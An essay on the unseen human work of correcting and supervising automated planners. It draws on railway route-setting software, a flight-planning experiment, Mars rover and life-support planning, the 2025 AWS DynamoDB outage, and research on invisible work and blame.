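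Only one of the ten signallers praised ARS without reservation, and he found it very predictable. At his centre, ARS did no more than follow the timetable, because there had been no money to program it for conflicts at junctions. One signaller is weak evidence, but his case suggests that ranking trains, rather than setting routes automatically, made ARS hard to predict.

### Ways of stepping in

In an older signal box, a train stops if the signaller does nothing, but with ARS it keeps going unless the signaller stops it. One signaller called this "reverse thinking". Every correction therefore had a deadline. In one of the 1999 videos, a signaller tried to hold a train back by blocking two signals, but ARS set the route first. "Damn, too late," he said. "The route has just called and caught me."

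Signallers had several ways to change what ARS would do, and each left them with something further to deal with.

| Way of stepping in | Effect | What the signaller still had to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Set a route by hand | Gave the chosen train its route | Act before ARS set a different one |
| Put a reminder on a signal | Stopped ARS from setting any route to or from that signal | Remove the reminder at the right moment |
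| Take a train out of ARS | Stopped ARS from routing that train | Route it by hand or put it back |
| Switch off a sub-area | Stopped ARS in one part of the workstation's area | Route every train there by hand |
| Apply a special timing pattern | Gave one train a ready-made path | Find the right code, and allow for that train getting priority over all others |
| Apply a contingency plan | Sent all trains in an area round a blockage | Find a plan that fitted the blockage |
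| Edit the timetable | Changed the plan ARS worked from | Use a separate computer |

Most signallers preferred reminders. A reminder was originally a metal collar placed over a lever to stop anyone pulling it, for example while people were working on the track. The on-screen version blocked ARS as well as the signaller, which made it a quick way to control the order of trains. To send train B ahead of train A, a signaller put a reminder on A's signal, waited for B to pass and then removed it.

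Signallers who used reminders did not have to predict what ARS would do, but they must sometimes have blocked it when it was about to make the right choice anyway. They also used reminders to hold a train for a minute and to protect people on the track. One signaller feared that staff were getting used to removing reminders and might one day remove the wrong one under pressure. Both former signallers said that reminders were not meant for controlling the order of trains, and Balfe recommended a separate device for that.

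A signaller in the 1999 videos said that during serious disruption he placed reminders everywhere to stop ARS, then had to override them whenever he wanted a train to move. He thought this was as much work as doing everything by hand.

Contingency plans could have replaced many of these small actions, but Balfe found no sign that any signaller had ever used one. The plans were too coarse to match real incidents. One former signaller explained that he would have had to block the whole line to keep certain trains away from a single broken junction. Most signallers did not know which plans existed, and nobody dealing with a blocked line had time to search a manual, even though a plan might have saved work later in the incident.

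Signallers also had to make some corrections repeatedly. At one centre, when empty trains left the depot early, ARS routed them into the station and delayed trains that were on time. The permanent fix was to change the weights, but this was expensive and needed extensive testing. Network Rail had to pay an outside company to do it, because privatisation had separated the railway from the team that developed ARS. Unless a fault affected safety, signallers usually had to wait for a periodic upgrade to fix it, and they watched for the fault every day until then.

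### The train that could not move

Balfe's clearest example of hidden work involves a train that has priority but cannot move, perhaps because it has broken down or another train is in the way. Automatic route setting (ARS) did not take this into account, so it kept the track free for the stuck train. Other trains that needed the track stopped at red signals, and ARS gave the signaller no explanation. Signallers called it "deaf and dumb" because it neither received nor gave information about such problems.

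A signaller might see several trains standing still, most of them with nothing wrong, and have to work out which one the others were waiting for. Querying ARS could help, but one former signaller remembered replies that attributed the problem to a conflicting train miles away. Once the signaller took the blocking train out of ARS, the others could move again. In one of the 1999 videos, a signaller did this with train 5D11, explaining that it could not go anywhere and was holding up the rest. He still had to route 5D11 by hand, or put it back into ARS, once it could move.

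Waiting for the problem to clear may have made it worse. Another signaller in the videos complained that a train gained priority as it got later. If so, a stuck train's priority at the junction increased as it stood there.

When a train got stuck, the cause was elsewhere. Signallers could take a train out of ARS with a simple command, and an observer would have noticed little beyond that. Balfe does not say how often trains got stuck like this or how long signallers took to find the cause, so the example shows what the hidden work involved but not how much of it there was.

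### Why signallers rarely edited the timetable

Staff in signalling centres could also correct the planner's data, as the van dispatcher could have done with the new closing time. A computer called the timetable processor let them change the timetable ARS used for trains in their area. With an accurate timetable, ARS could have handled many of these trains without further help.

Staff found the timetable processor hard to use. A signaller in the 1999 videos, who had taught himself to work it, described it as slow, unfriendly technology from 1988. He added that it was "not really anyone's job to do that". By 2010 an upgrade had made the machine much easier to use, but editing the timetable was still nobody's job, and Balfe doubted that centres would get the full benefit. She gives no figures for its use before or after the upgrade. Her account suggests that making the machine easier to use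 was not enough, because somebody also needed the time and responsibility to use it.

The lack of editing was most obvious when engineers closed a stretch of track. Network Rail's planning department was supposed to enter new paths around the closure, but according to Balfe this happened quite rarely. In one video, the timetable sent train 4L82 through closed track, and the signaller had to route it round by hand. Closures gave signallers more of this work at the same time as extra phone calls and paperwork. At the one centre where planners regularly entered the new paths, a signaller remarked that "someone somewhere is doing their work".

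Even on ordinary days, ARS could not recognise a train if a single code was missing from its timetable entry. Planners were used to leaving codes out, because signallers in areas without ARS could easily fill the gaps. The planners worked far from the signalling centres, and signallers had no formal way to send them complaints, so planners often learned of a mistake only after it had delayed a train. Dutch signallers, by contrast, already dealt with disruption by changing the timetable, and Swedish researchers had proposed a similar method called control by re-planning.

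### What an observer could count

Balfe watched 21 signallers in 24 sessions at eight workstations to find out how they divided their time. Each session ran for 90 minutes from 4.30 in the afternoon, and every five seconds she recorded what the signaller was doing. Most sessions were uneventful, and only three involved major problems with the track or equipment.

| Activity | Average share of the session |
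| --- | --- |
| Monitoring the screens | 48% |
| Quiet time, such as chatting or making tea | 22% |
| Planning, such as looking up timetables and delays | 11% |
| Intervening | 9% |
| Talking to other staff about the trains | 8% |

The remaining time went mostly on cameras at level crossings, which only one of the four centres had.

Signallers intervened mainly with a trackerball, and each intervention took about 8 seconds on average. Nine per cent of 90 minutes is about 8 minutes, enough for roughly 60 interventions, or one every minute and a half. Signallers therefore corrected or supplemented ARS often, even on quiet afternoons.

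However, the 9 per cent excludes part of the work of intervening, because Balfe counted trackerball use as intervention only when the signaller pressed the button. In a pilot study, she had noticed that signallers often sat upright with a hand on the trackerball, staring at one spot on the screen, while they waited for the right moment to act. In the main study, she recorded this as "active monitoring", along with other upright, attentive watching. If a signaller watched a junction for 40 seconds and then clicked, she would have recorded most of that time as monitoring, although the watching was part of the intervention.

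Signallers spent 21 per cent of the session on active monitoring. If all of it was preparation for stepping in, the work of intervening took 30 per cent of the session rather than 9, not counting planning or phone calls. The true figure is probably lower, since signallers also monitored actively without intending to act. Balfe could not separate the two kinds of monitoring because her method did not allow her to ask signallers what they were thinking.

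Signallers rarely stopped watching for long. None spent more than 2 minutes 55 seconds away from the workstation at a time, and those Balfe interviewed were generally willing to leave it for two to five minutes. One signaller said he needed to be about "six trains ahead". ARS had taken over much of the button pressing, but signallers still had to maintain what Bainbridge called working storage, and they now had to predict ARS as well as the trains.

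### Who stepped in most

Balfe also asked the signallers how far they agreed with 19 statements about ARS, such as "I understand how ARS works". She sorted them into groups with low, medium and high levels of intervention, relative to others at the same workstation. Those who intervened most were less likely to say that they understood how ARS worked or why it made its decisions. They also trusted it less and found it less predictable.

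The interviews suggest that poor understanding of ARS may have led to more interventions because the easiest kind, putting on a reminder, required little knowledge of the system. Signallers who were unsure what ARS would do often put a reminder on to make certain. Where a correction depends on knowing the reasons for the plan, as it did for Finegold's engineer, poor understanding could instead lead to fewer interventions.

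The evidence for this link is weak. Balfe excluded repeat sessions and two sessions with significant disruption, which left 19 signallers. She then compared the eight who intervened least with the five who intervened most, and compared groups in the same way for monitoring and quiet time. With 19 statements and three activities, there were 57 possible comparisons, of which about three would look significant by chance alone. Nine looked significant, seven of them for intervention. That is more than chance would suggest, but the answers are not independent, since a signaller who dislikes ARS will probably rate it poorly on several statements. The study also relied on signallers' ratings of their own understanding, without testing it.

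The cause could also run the other way, because a signaller who keeps overriding ARS has fewer chances to see what it would have done, and so learns less about it. It is unclear, too, whether each signaller has a consistent level of intervention. Balfe watched one signaller at the same workstation on two days when trains were running smoothly, and the signaller intervened much more on one day than on the other.

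The way the railway assigned blame may also have discouraged signallers from intervening. Network Rail attributed each delay to whoever had caused it. One signaller told Balfe that if he stopped ARS from making a stupid move, the resulting delay would count against him, so "it's better not to step in". Most signallers disagreed and considered themselves responsible for the trains whatever ARS did. Still, his comment is an example of the double bind that Woods described, and it gives a reason for not intervening that is unrelated to effort.

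### The same signallers with and without ARS

ARS was useful, though interviews about its faults can make it sound useless. In *Impact of Automation* (2014), Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six experienced London signallers on a training simulator. Each signaller worked the same half hour of timetable three times, once with ARS, once by hand and once with "auto-routes", a simpler kind of automation that sends every arriving train along one fixed path until the signaller cancels it. Halfway through each run, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, so the signaller had to send trains round it.

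Every two minutes, the signallers rated their workload on a nine-point scale. The simulator scored their performance against the timetable.

| Measure | ARS | Auto-routes | By hand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average workload before the closure | 1.77 | 3.31 | 4.40 |
| Average workload after the closure | 3.69 | 4.37 | 5.52 |
| Performance over the whole half hour | 84.8% | 81.8% | 75.2% |

Signallers using ARS had the lowest workload and the best average performance, and their scores varied least from one signaller to another. Even after the platform closed, they reported less work with ARS than with manual control in normal running. This is strong evidence that correcting ARS took no more effort than ARS saved, at least in a disruption of this kind.

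The closure raised workload most with ARS, by almost two points compared with just over one in the other conditions. Signallers had to protect the closed platform in every condition, but with ARS they also had to stop the software from sending trains there. They used reminders nearly five times as much with ARS as with auto-routes. Balfe and colleagues suggest that the larger rise reflects the mental effort of getting back into the task, since a signaller working by hand was already routing every train when the platform closed.

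Signallers performed nearly as well with auto-routes as with ARS. The difference was not statistically significant, and two of the six signallers scored higher with auto-routes. The workload results are less clear, because the 2014 paper reports a significant difference between ARS and auto-routes, while Balfe's thesis, which describes the same experiment, reports none. An experiment with only six people cannot show how much the more complex software added.

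The simulator also left out much of what signallers complained about. A researcher announced the platform closure, so signallers did not have to notice a problem or search for its cause, as they would with a stuck train. The design kept phone calls to a minimum, whereas a real incident brings many. The simulator gave only one performance score for each half hour, so the results do not show whether ARS still improved performance after the closure.

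These differences may explain why one former signaller told Balfe that ARS made the job far easier over a whole day but "far harder" during a disturbance. Some signallers said ARS helped in an incident by running the rest of the area while they dealt with the trouble. Others did not trust it to do that. Their trust probably depended on how well ARS was programmed for their area.

The disrupted part of each run also lasted only 15 minutes, but delays on a real railway can spread for hours. One signaller told Balfe about a colleague who had turned away from the workstation while saying how fantastic ARS was. By the time he looked back, ARS had made such a mess that it took him about the rest of his shift to fix it.

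## Do the same difficulties appear in flight planning, space operations and cloud computing?

Signallers had to correct ARS before it acted, and they could see little of its reasoning. An experiment with airline pilots published in 1994 comes close to separating these difficulties, because its software suggested a route once and then waited for the pilot to decide.

### A poor route, offered early

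En-route flight planning means changing an aircraft's route after take-off, for example because of a storm, a closed airport or a sick passenger. Pilots do this with air traffic controllers and airline dispatchers, and must weigh safety against fuel, time and comfort. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested a program that drew routes and weather on a map of the United States and calculated the fuel and flying time for up to four routes at once.

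Thirty pilots from eight major airlines took part, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each used one of three versions of the program, chosen at random, to solve the same four problems. In the "sketching" version, pilots drew their own routes from point to point. The "constraints" version also let them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. The "automatic" version had both tools and also displayed a suggested route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one.

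The third problem was designed so that the computer would suggest a risky route. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, thunderstorms lay across a wide area, some too high to fly over. The computer automatically suggested an eastern route that avoided all forecast turbulence and rain but ran between two severe storms. The program treated the forecast as certain, but summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable, and these two could have merged. Layton and colleagues considered a western route better, despite some turbulence late in the flight.

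| Version | Pilots who chose the poor eastern route | Pilots who worked out routes in more than one direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sketching | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Constraints | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Rejecting the computer's route took only a few clicks, and the program never changed a route that a pilot had drawn. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group also worked out an alternative in detail, so they weren't lazy. Layton and colleagues therefore rejected "overreliance" as too shallow an explanation.

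Several pilots in this group made the same mistake. They looked at the eastern route the computer suggested, worked out a western one and checked it for turbulence. When they found moderate turbulence in the last third of the flight, they rejected the western route on that criterion alone, saw no other option and went back to the computer's suggestion. They did not ask what would happen on the eastern route if the forecast was wrong. One of them had compared the eastern route's fuel and time with the original route's before he looked at the weather. He said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

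These pilots needed to work out what the program had left out, which the line on the map did not show. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of support as pushing pilots to reason backward from a recommendation, and compares it with software that helps pilots assess their surroundings throughout a normal flight.

The pilots' behaviour on an easier problem suggests why drawing a route helped. On a flight from Portland to the Chicago area, nine of the ten pilots in each group with computer-generated routes chose the computer's path, which passed close to the north side of a storm. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose that path, and six chose one farther north. The difference was statistically significant, though both paths were acceptable. To draw the next leg, the sketchers had to zoom in on the point where the two paths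 separated, which showed them how close the storm was. Some wondered aloud whether it might move.

Making people do more of the planning does not guarantee a better plan, and some sketchers chose poor routes. On another problem, four of the ten sketchers routed the flight south of a storm into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 per cent more fuel. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the winds. On the Texas problem, one sketcher went all the way round the storms to the east and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route needed. The one sketcher who chose the poor eastern route did so without any suggestion, by picking whichever next point looked safest.

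The headline result rests on a small number of pilots. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer NASA report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change of route, which means four pilots instead of one. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least this wide between two groups of ten would still appear about 30 per cent of the time. The pilots' spoken comments are better evidence than the count because they show how some of them came to accept the route.

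Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, drew on tests of the same three designs with 27 airline dispatchers as well as the 30 pilots. They concluded that a suggestion made early in a person's thinking can change how that person sees the situation and, if it is poor, can strongly influence them towards a poor decision. Keeping a person "in the loop" is therefore a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the planner has already affected the judgement of the person who is supposed to catch its mistakes.

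### A day's plan for a Mars rover

Pilots in the experiment had to choose one route, but a plan for a Mars rover, like a delivery route, contains many activities that depend on one another. NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, in January 2004, and staff on Earth made a plan for each one every Martian day.

Mission staff used MAPGEN, a system in which people and software build the plan together. Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues call this kind of system "mixed-initiative" in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*. According to NASA's description in *MAPGEN*, it combined an existing program for editing activities and modelling resources with an automated planner that enforced the mission's rules. Staff could therefore intervene while the plan was still taking shape. SpaceNews reported that when changes in timing could not resolve a conflict, the software could reject tasks that scientists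 had given a lower priority.

Even a small change to such a plan can be awkward, as in this invented example. A rover is due to take photographs from 11:20 to 12:20, drive from 13:00 to 14:30, and send data to a passing orbiter at 14:45. It cannot drive while taking photographs or sending data. If the scientists add another hour of photographs, the rover cannot start its 90-minute drive until 13:20 and will finish at 14:50 at the earliest, five minutes after it should have started sending data.

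Software that enforces the rules can catch this conflict at once, so the person doesn't have to search for it, but they still have to choose a remedy. The rover could start photographing five minutes earlier, but its camera heater would also have to come on earlier and might take power from something else. It could also take fewer photographs or skip the drive. All of these plans obey the rules, but the scientists may care a great deal which one is chosen.

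If the software can rearrange the whole day, it may return a valid plan with six changes when staff asked for one. They then have to check the other five. To change one activity safely, staff need the software to stay as close as possible to the old plan and to show them anything else it moved.

Bresina and colleagues, who developed the system NASA deployed, described its shortcomings as well as its capabilities. *Mixed-Initiative Planning in Space Mission Operations* (Bresina and Morris, 2007) examined issues of control and awareness, and reported that lessons from MAPGEN had influenced the design of planning software for the later Mars Science Laboratory mission.

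MAPGEN's developers told SpaceNews that mission staff estimated the gain in science at between 20 and 40 per cent. This is the best-known figure for MAPGEN's value, but even if it is right, it measures what the rovers achieved, not how much work it took to change a plan.

### Life support that ran by itself

Engineers at NASA's Johnson Space Center wanted people to do much less of the planning, so they built software to run life-support equipment day and night with only occasional human intervention. *Intelligent Control of Life Support for Space Missions*, by Schreckenghost, Thronesbery and colleagues, describes two systems the team tested on the ground.

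The earlier system ran from October to December 1997, during a test in which four people lived in a sealed habitat for 91 days. It moved gases between the habitat and a chamber where wheat turned carbon dioxide into enough oxygen for one of the four. The later system ran for a year, until spring 2002, and cleaned waste water to drinking standard, partly with microbes.

Both used software in three layers. The top layer planned the tasks needed to reach the engineers' goals, and the middle layer broke each task into steps that suited the current conditions. The bottom layer sent commands to the equipment and reported the effects back up so the layers above could adjust. This made manual work difficult. If an engineer shut a valve for a repair, the software might reopen it to bring a gas back to its target level.

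Switching everything off would have prevented that, but would also have stopped the parts that were working. Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues observed in *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars* that many systems made the user choose between automatic and manual operation. A crew on Mars would need to disable part of the automation for maintenance and repairs while the rest kept them alive. The paper calls this "adjustable autonomy", meaning that a system can change how much it does by itself while running.

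Schreckenghost and colleagues made several changes of this kind:

| What an engineer needed | What the software allowed |
| --- | --- |
| To work by hand without conflicting commands | Suspending one procedure, or all automatic commands to a subsystem |
| To keep the software up to date during manual work | Continued monitoring and warnings while a person was in control |
| To calibrate or repair a sensor | Taking it offline without stopping automatic control |
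| To correct a target level or a warning threshold | Changing it while the software ran |
| To catch up after being away | Summaries of trends, faults, and past actions with their effects |

Continued monitoring helps with both safety and the return to automatic control. Software that has tracked the manual work has a record of which valves the engineer moved, so it doesn't resume with outdated information. Suspending commands could also protect people directly, for example by preventing the software from injecting carbon dioxide into the plant chamber while somebody was inside.

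Producing the summaries took more effort than displaying the software's records. A record might refer to "v0102", which the engineers knew as the blower valve. The engineers also thought in terms of operating modes, which the control software did not need, so the developers had to write extra software to recognise and name them. Without it, the engineers would have had to translate the records themselves before deciding what to do.

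Some of the work remained. During the water test, one engineer each week checked the system three or four times a day, including weekends, because no software alerted people who were elsewhere. Engineers used phone and email to tell one another about manual changes. Software to settle who was in charge when several people gave commands was still at an early stage.

The main measurements are of staff time. In earlier tests, engineers had staffed the controls for two eight-hour shifts a day, or 112 hours a week. The gas system typically needed six to eight hours a week, plus six hours each time the crew's waste was burned and three hours for each planting or harvest. A week with two burns and no planting or harvest would have taken 18 to 20 hours. That is a large saving, but 12 of those hours would have gone to burning waste, an unusual task.

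These hours show how much attention the system needed, but they don't separate the time engineers spent understanding a problem from the time they spent fixing it. Some of the problems were hard to foresee. Microbes clogged the water processor, and engineers had to clear them by hand. When wheat died because nutrients had leached away, engineers had to plant extra crops and adjust the nutrients. The equipment was also new, so engineers often suspended automatic control to try a better way of running it.

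### An outage that software could not repair

Johnson's engineers could suspend their software before they started work. But in October 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other organisations, had to step in after an automated planner had broken down. The company's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the incident in detail.

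DynamoDB is an AWS database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs look up its address in the internet's directory, the Domain Name System (DNS). DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which change whenever AWS adds equipment or a machine fails. A program called the DNS Planner checks the available equipment and regularly makes a new plan for where to send traffic. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, carry out the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails.

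The system failed through an unlucky coincidence between two Enactors, called A and B here:

1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force and began to apply it. Unusual delays then held it up.
2. The Planner kept making newer plans, and Enactor B quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. Enactor A, still relying on its original check, wrote its old plan over the new one at DynamoDB's main address for the region.
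4. Enactor B cleaned up by deleting plans that were far out of date, including the old plan that A had just put into effect.

The deletion left the address record empty, so programs could no longer find DynamoDB. It also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan. Like the van dispatcher, Enactor A took so long that its earlier check was out of date. Better judgement by a supervisor would not have helped at this stage, because AWS describes no point at which anyone could have approved or stopped the old plan.

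Engineers had to repair the records by hand, and then deal with what the failure had disturbed. These are the main times, in US Pacific time:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11:48 p.m., 19 October | The address record becomes empty |
| 12:38 a.m., 20 October | Engineers identify DynamoDB's DNS records as the source |
| 1:15 a.m. | Temporary fixes restore important internal tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | All the DNS information is back |
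| 4:14 a.m. | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the software that manages AWS's servers |
| 5:28 a.m. | Customers can start new virtual servers again, with limits |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers turn off an automatic safeguard that is removing working equipment |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers turn the safeguard back on |
| 2:20 p.m. | The main disruption ends |

Engineers needed 50 minutes to find the source and another 107 to finish restoring the records. The failure had also disabled some of their tools, which they had to get working before they could continue. A supervisor's ability to step in can therefore depend on the system that has failed.

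The outage continued after the records were restored. The main disruption lasted 14 hours and 32 minutes, about 82 per cent of it after 2:25 a.m. AWS's server management software has to check in with each physical server every few minutes to keep a "lease" on it. The check depends on DynamoDB, so many leases expired during the failure. Virtual servers that were already running kept running, but AWS could not start new ones on a physical server without a lease.

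When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that its attempts timed out. Each failure added another attempt to the queue, so the software stayed busy without making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies before they reduced the incoming work and restarted selected machines, which cleared the queues.

That recovery caused more trouble because new virtual servers started up faster than another program could send them their network settings. Automatic health checks then marked working equipment as faulty and took it out of service, put it back when the next check succeeded, and sometimes removed it again. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the safeguard that was removing the equipment, and they left it off for more than four and a half hours, until the virtual server service had recovered. The engineers had to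 stop one automated system from undoing a repair to others, and to judge when it was safe to turn it back on.

AWS also turned off the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide. They were still off after the outage ended, and AWS said it would fix the fault and add protections before turning them on again.

The company's precise times are a poor measure of human effort, because much of the delay was machines working through backlogs and the summary doesn't give the number of engineers on each problem or the commands they used. The 12 hours after the DNS repair therefore can't be counted as 12 hours of hidden work. They do show that correcting the original fault can be a small part of restoring a system when other software has reacted to that fault.

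### What recurs, and what doesn't

The most common difficulty is finding out what the software has assumed or what state it has left the system in. Pilots needed to know that the route planner ignored uncertainty in the forecast, Johnson's engineers needed summaries when they returned after hours away, and AWS's engineers had to trace the outage to an empty record. The route planner did not keep replanning, so this difficulty can arise without a fast planning loop.

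Keeping a manual change in force is a problem in fewer settings. The problem arose with the life-support software, AWS's health checks and ARS, which signallers used reminders to hold back, because all three systems kept acting while people worked. A pilot's sketched route, by contrast, stayed as drawn. Planners that run once and then wait avoid this problem, but they can't respond by themselves when conditions change.

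Knock-on effects were severe at AWS, where one missing address disrupted services that had no faults of their own. In the experiment, changing a pilot's route affected only one simulated aircraft. A real change would also have involved air traffic controllers and perhaps other flights, so the experiment probably understates the work of dealing with knock-on effects.

Other difficulties appear only in particular cases. Only the flight-planning studies tested whether an early suggestion distorts a person's judgement, and they used one program. The sequence of events between the two Enactors was specific to AWS's design, and the clogged microbes were specific to equipment that was partly biological.

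The published figures cover route choices, an estimated gain in science, staff hours and the length of an outage. None of them measures how long a person spends on the visible act compared with preparing for it and dealing with its effects. An observer could collect that data by asking engineers to talk through a repair as they made it, as the pilots did while choosing their routes.

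## Why do designers and managers not see this work?

A firm that buys an automated planner usually has to justify the expense. The easy way is to list the tasks its staff do now and cross off the ones the software will take over. If three dispatchers each spend six hours a day drawing up routes, the planner appears to save 18 hours a day. Supervising the planner is not on the list, because nobody had to do it before the firm had one.

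Researchers call the belief behind this calculation the "substitution myth". It holds that a machine can replace a person in a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) attributes the term to a 1997 paper by Nadine Sarter and colleagues. Critics usually trace the belief itself to a list published in 1951.

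### The list of 1951

The list comes from *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), a report by Paul Fitts and nine other psychologists. The American board that paid for it was planning future equipment for air traffic control, and needed to know which functions to give to people and which to machines. The psychologists compared the two as they stood at the time:

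| People appeared better at | Machines appeared better at |
| --- | --- |
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant facts | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
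| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

Machines have since overtaken people at several of the abilities on the left, but critics object more to how designers use the list. Read literally, the list means automating whatever machines do better and leaving the rest to the operator. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argued that this approach cannot improve coordination between people and automation. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at".) A designer who asks only "who does what" treats automation as a transfer of tasks, but in practice it changes how people work and makes them adapt their skills and routines. Dekker and Woods thought it more urgent to ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

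Automating one task can make several others harder. Dispatchers who no longer draw up the routes, for example, have to look them up whenever a customer asks about a parcel or a driver reports a puncture.

Fitts gets more blame for this than he deserves. The chapter that contains the list also urges "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and "take over" if they break down. De Winter and Dodou point to another passage, which states that a controller cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency without having understood the traffic at that moment and for a short time before. Bainbridge made a similar argument about working storage 32 years later.

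At least one criticism rests on a misquotation. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) quotes Fitts as writing that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". The words come from an early nineteenth-century mechanics textbook. The foreword to Fitts's report quotes them to illustrate an outlook that psychologists were abandoning, and then endorses the principle that engineers should make machines to suit people.

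Fitts later called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". The list probably outlasted his warnings because its eleven short statements are easy to remember and apply, while the warnings are in the surrounding pages. De Winter and Dodou agree with another researcher's remark that people cite the report far more often than they read it.

### Work that leaves no trace

Social scientists who study workplaces have a broader explanation, which applies even without automation. In *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983), Lucy Suchman of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center argued that designers of office systems recognised that procedures were central to office work but tended to ignore the work of carrying them out. She illustrated this work with a case from an accounting office. A procedure might tell a clerk to pay a bill after matching it with the order and the delivery note. If the delivery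 note is missing, the clerk has to find out whether the goods ever came, which the procedure may not cover. In her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman argued that people use a plan as a resource for deciding what to do, and that it does not determine each step.

Specifications for planning software can also leave out the work behind an intervention. To a programmer, "The dispatcher can move a stop to another van" is a complete requirement, and nothing in it prompts anyone to ask how the dispatcher will know the move is right.

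Star and Strauss (1999) argued in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People infer it from indicators such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs. When an organisation reduces a job to a few formal indicators, any work they miss goes unseen, and sometimes the worker does too.

One of their examples is nursing, much of which happens in the background of a patient's treatment. Calming a frightened patient takes time and skill, but it doesn't fit within any one of the diagnostic categories that hospitals use, so medical records had no obvious place for it. One nurse complained to researchers that hospitals had lumped nurses in with the cost of the room. *Classifying Nursing Work* describes how nursing researchers responded by creating a standard list of what nurses do, so that hospitals could recognise and compare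 the work.

A successful intervention in a plan leaves even less evidence of the work. Suppose a dispatcher learns that a loading bay closes early and spends six minutes moving the stop so the parcel arrives on time. The manager's indicator shows only an on-time delivery, as it would have if the planner had been right from the start. The firm's figures count it as a success for the planner.

People can lose sight of such work even when they do it themselves. Hollnagel and Dekker describe a 1996 study by Richard Cook and David Woods of anaesthetic teams using new equipment to monitor patients during heart bypass. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the teams had to configure the display before every operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors and chose which readings to show in a particular window. The teams grew so used to the result that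 they called it the "normal" screen.

Hollnagel and Dekker call this a gap between "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done", and argue that systems mostly function because people adapt to fill it. If so, the staff are in an awkward position, because the better they adapt, the less reason the designer has to change the equipment.

### What the figures leave out

Planning software can easily log every override, but it has no way to log a dispatcher's thinking. Suppose a firm's dispatchers make 40 changes a day like the move between two vans described earlier. The log would show 40 drags of 5 seconds each, or 3 minutes and 20 seconds. With the thinking included, each change takes 365 seconds, so a manager who planned staffing from the log would assign nobody to work that takes just over four hours a day, or half of one person's shift.

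The log would also omit every time a dispatcher checked a route, decided the planner was right and left it alone. The firm depends on those checks to catch mistakes. A change in the number of overrides is also hard to interpret, because a fall from 40 to 20 could mean that the planner has improved or that the dispatchers have stopped checking.

*A Web on the Wind*, Nardi's (1998) introduction to a collection of research on invisible work, summarises Michael Muller's study of telephone operators at the American company US West, which found a similar problem with standard measures. Telephone companies often defined directory enquiries as routine and scripted them second by second, but Muller found that operators used extensive knowledge to help customers whose requests were unclear. The designers of a partly automated service had worked from a "canonical call", which hid how much real calls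 varied, and their first design was poor.

Muller and his colleagues then redesigned the service using a method that involved staff. They changed how the dialogue divided time and content between the machine and the operator. The new version did better with customers and operators, and it reduced the time spent on each enquiry. The time saving probably mattered most to managers, because they already measured it. Muller objected that the usual methods of modelling such work "do not let the researcher know that something has been left out".

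Organisations also lose track of the work when one department makes the saving and another bears the cost. Fitts and his colleagues found an early case in American control centres, which had installed new boards to display the progress of flights. The older boards had suited training on the job, but with the new ones, assistants in most centres could no longer see what the controller was doing. They could not help with much of the controller's work and learned little of it. The psychologists warned that the aviation authority might soon have to set up special schools for controllers. The price of a new board would not have included the cost of a school.

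A delivery firm can divide its accounts in the same way. The IT department buys the planner and reports the hours it saves, while the operations department employs the dispatchers who have to correct it. Each department can report its own budget honestly without anyone adding up the total. Timetable editing on the British railway was nobody's job, and it was similarly overlooked.

Nardi writes that when managers reorganise, they allot no time or staff to work that nobody has recognised. Apple closed its company library during budget cuts in the late 1990s, although Nardi considered it perhaps the best industrial library in the world. An executive who toured it at the last minute remarked, "The engineers should already know all this, shouldn't they?" Any hours the engineers later lost looking for information would have come out of other budgets.

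### Who gets the blame

Accident investigations can miss the hidden work, even though investigators go through events minute by minute, because the records they rely on have the same gaps. Investigators can tell from a log that an operator had a button that would have stopped the plan and did not press it, but not how long the operator would have needed to discover that pressing it was right. People who know the outcome can then blame the operator for not acting, which is one side of the double bind that Woods described in 1985.

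Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human operator who had limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology.

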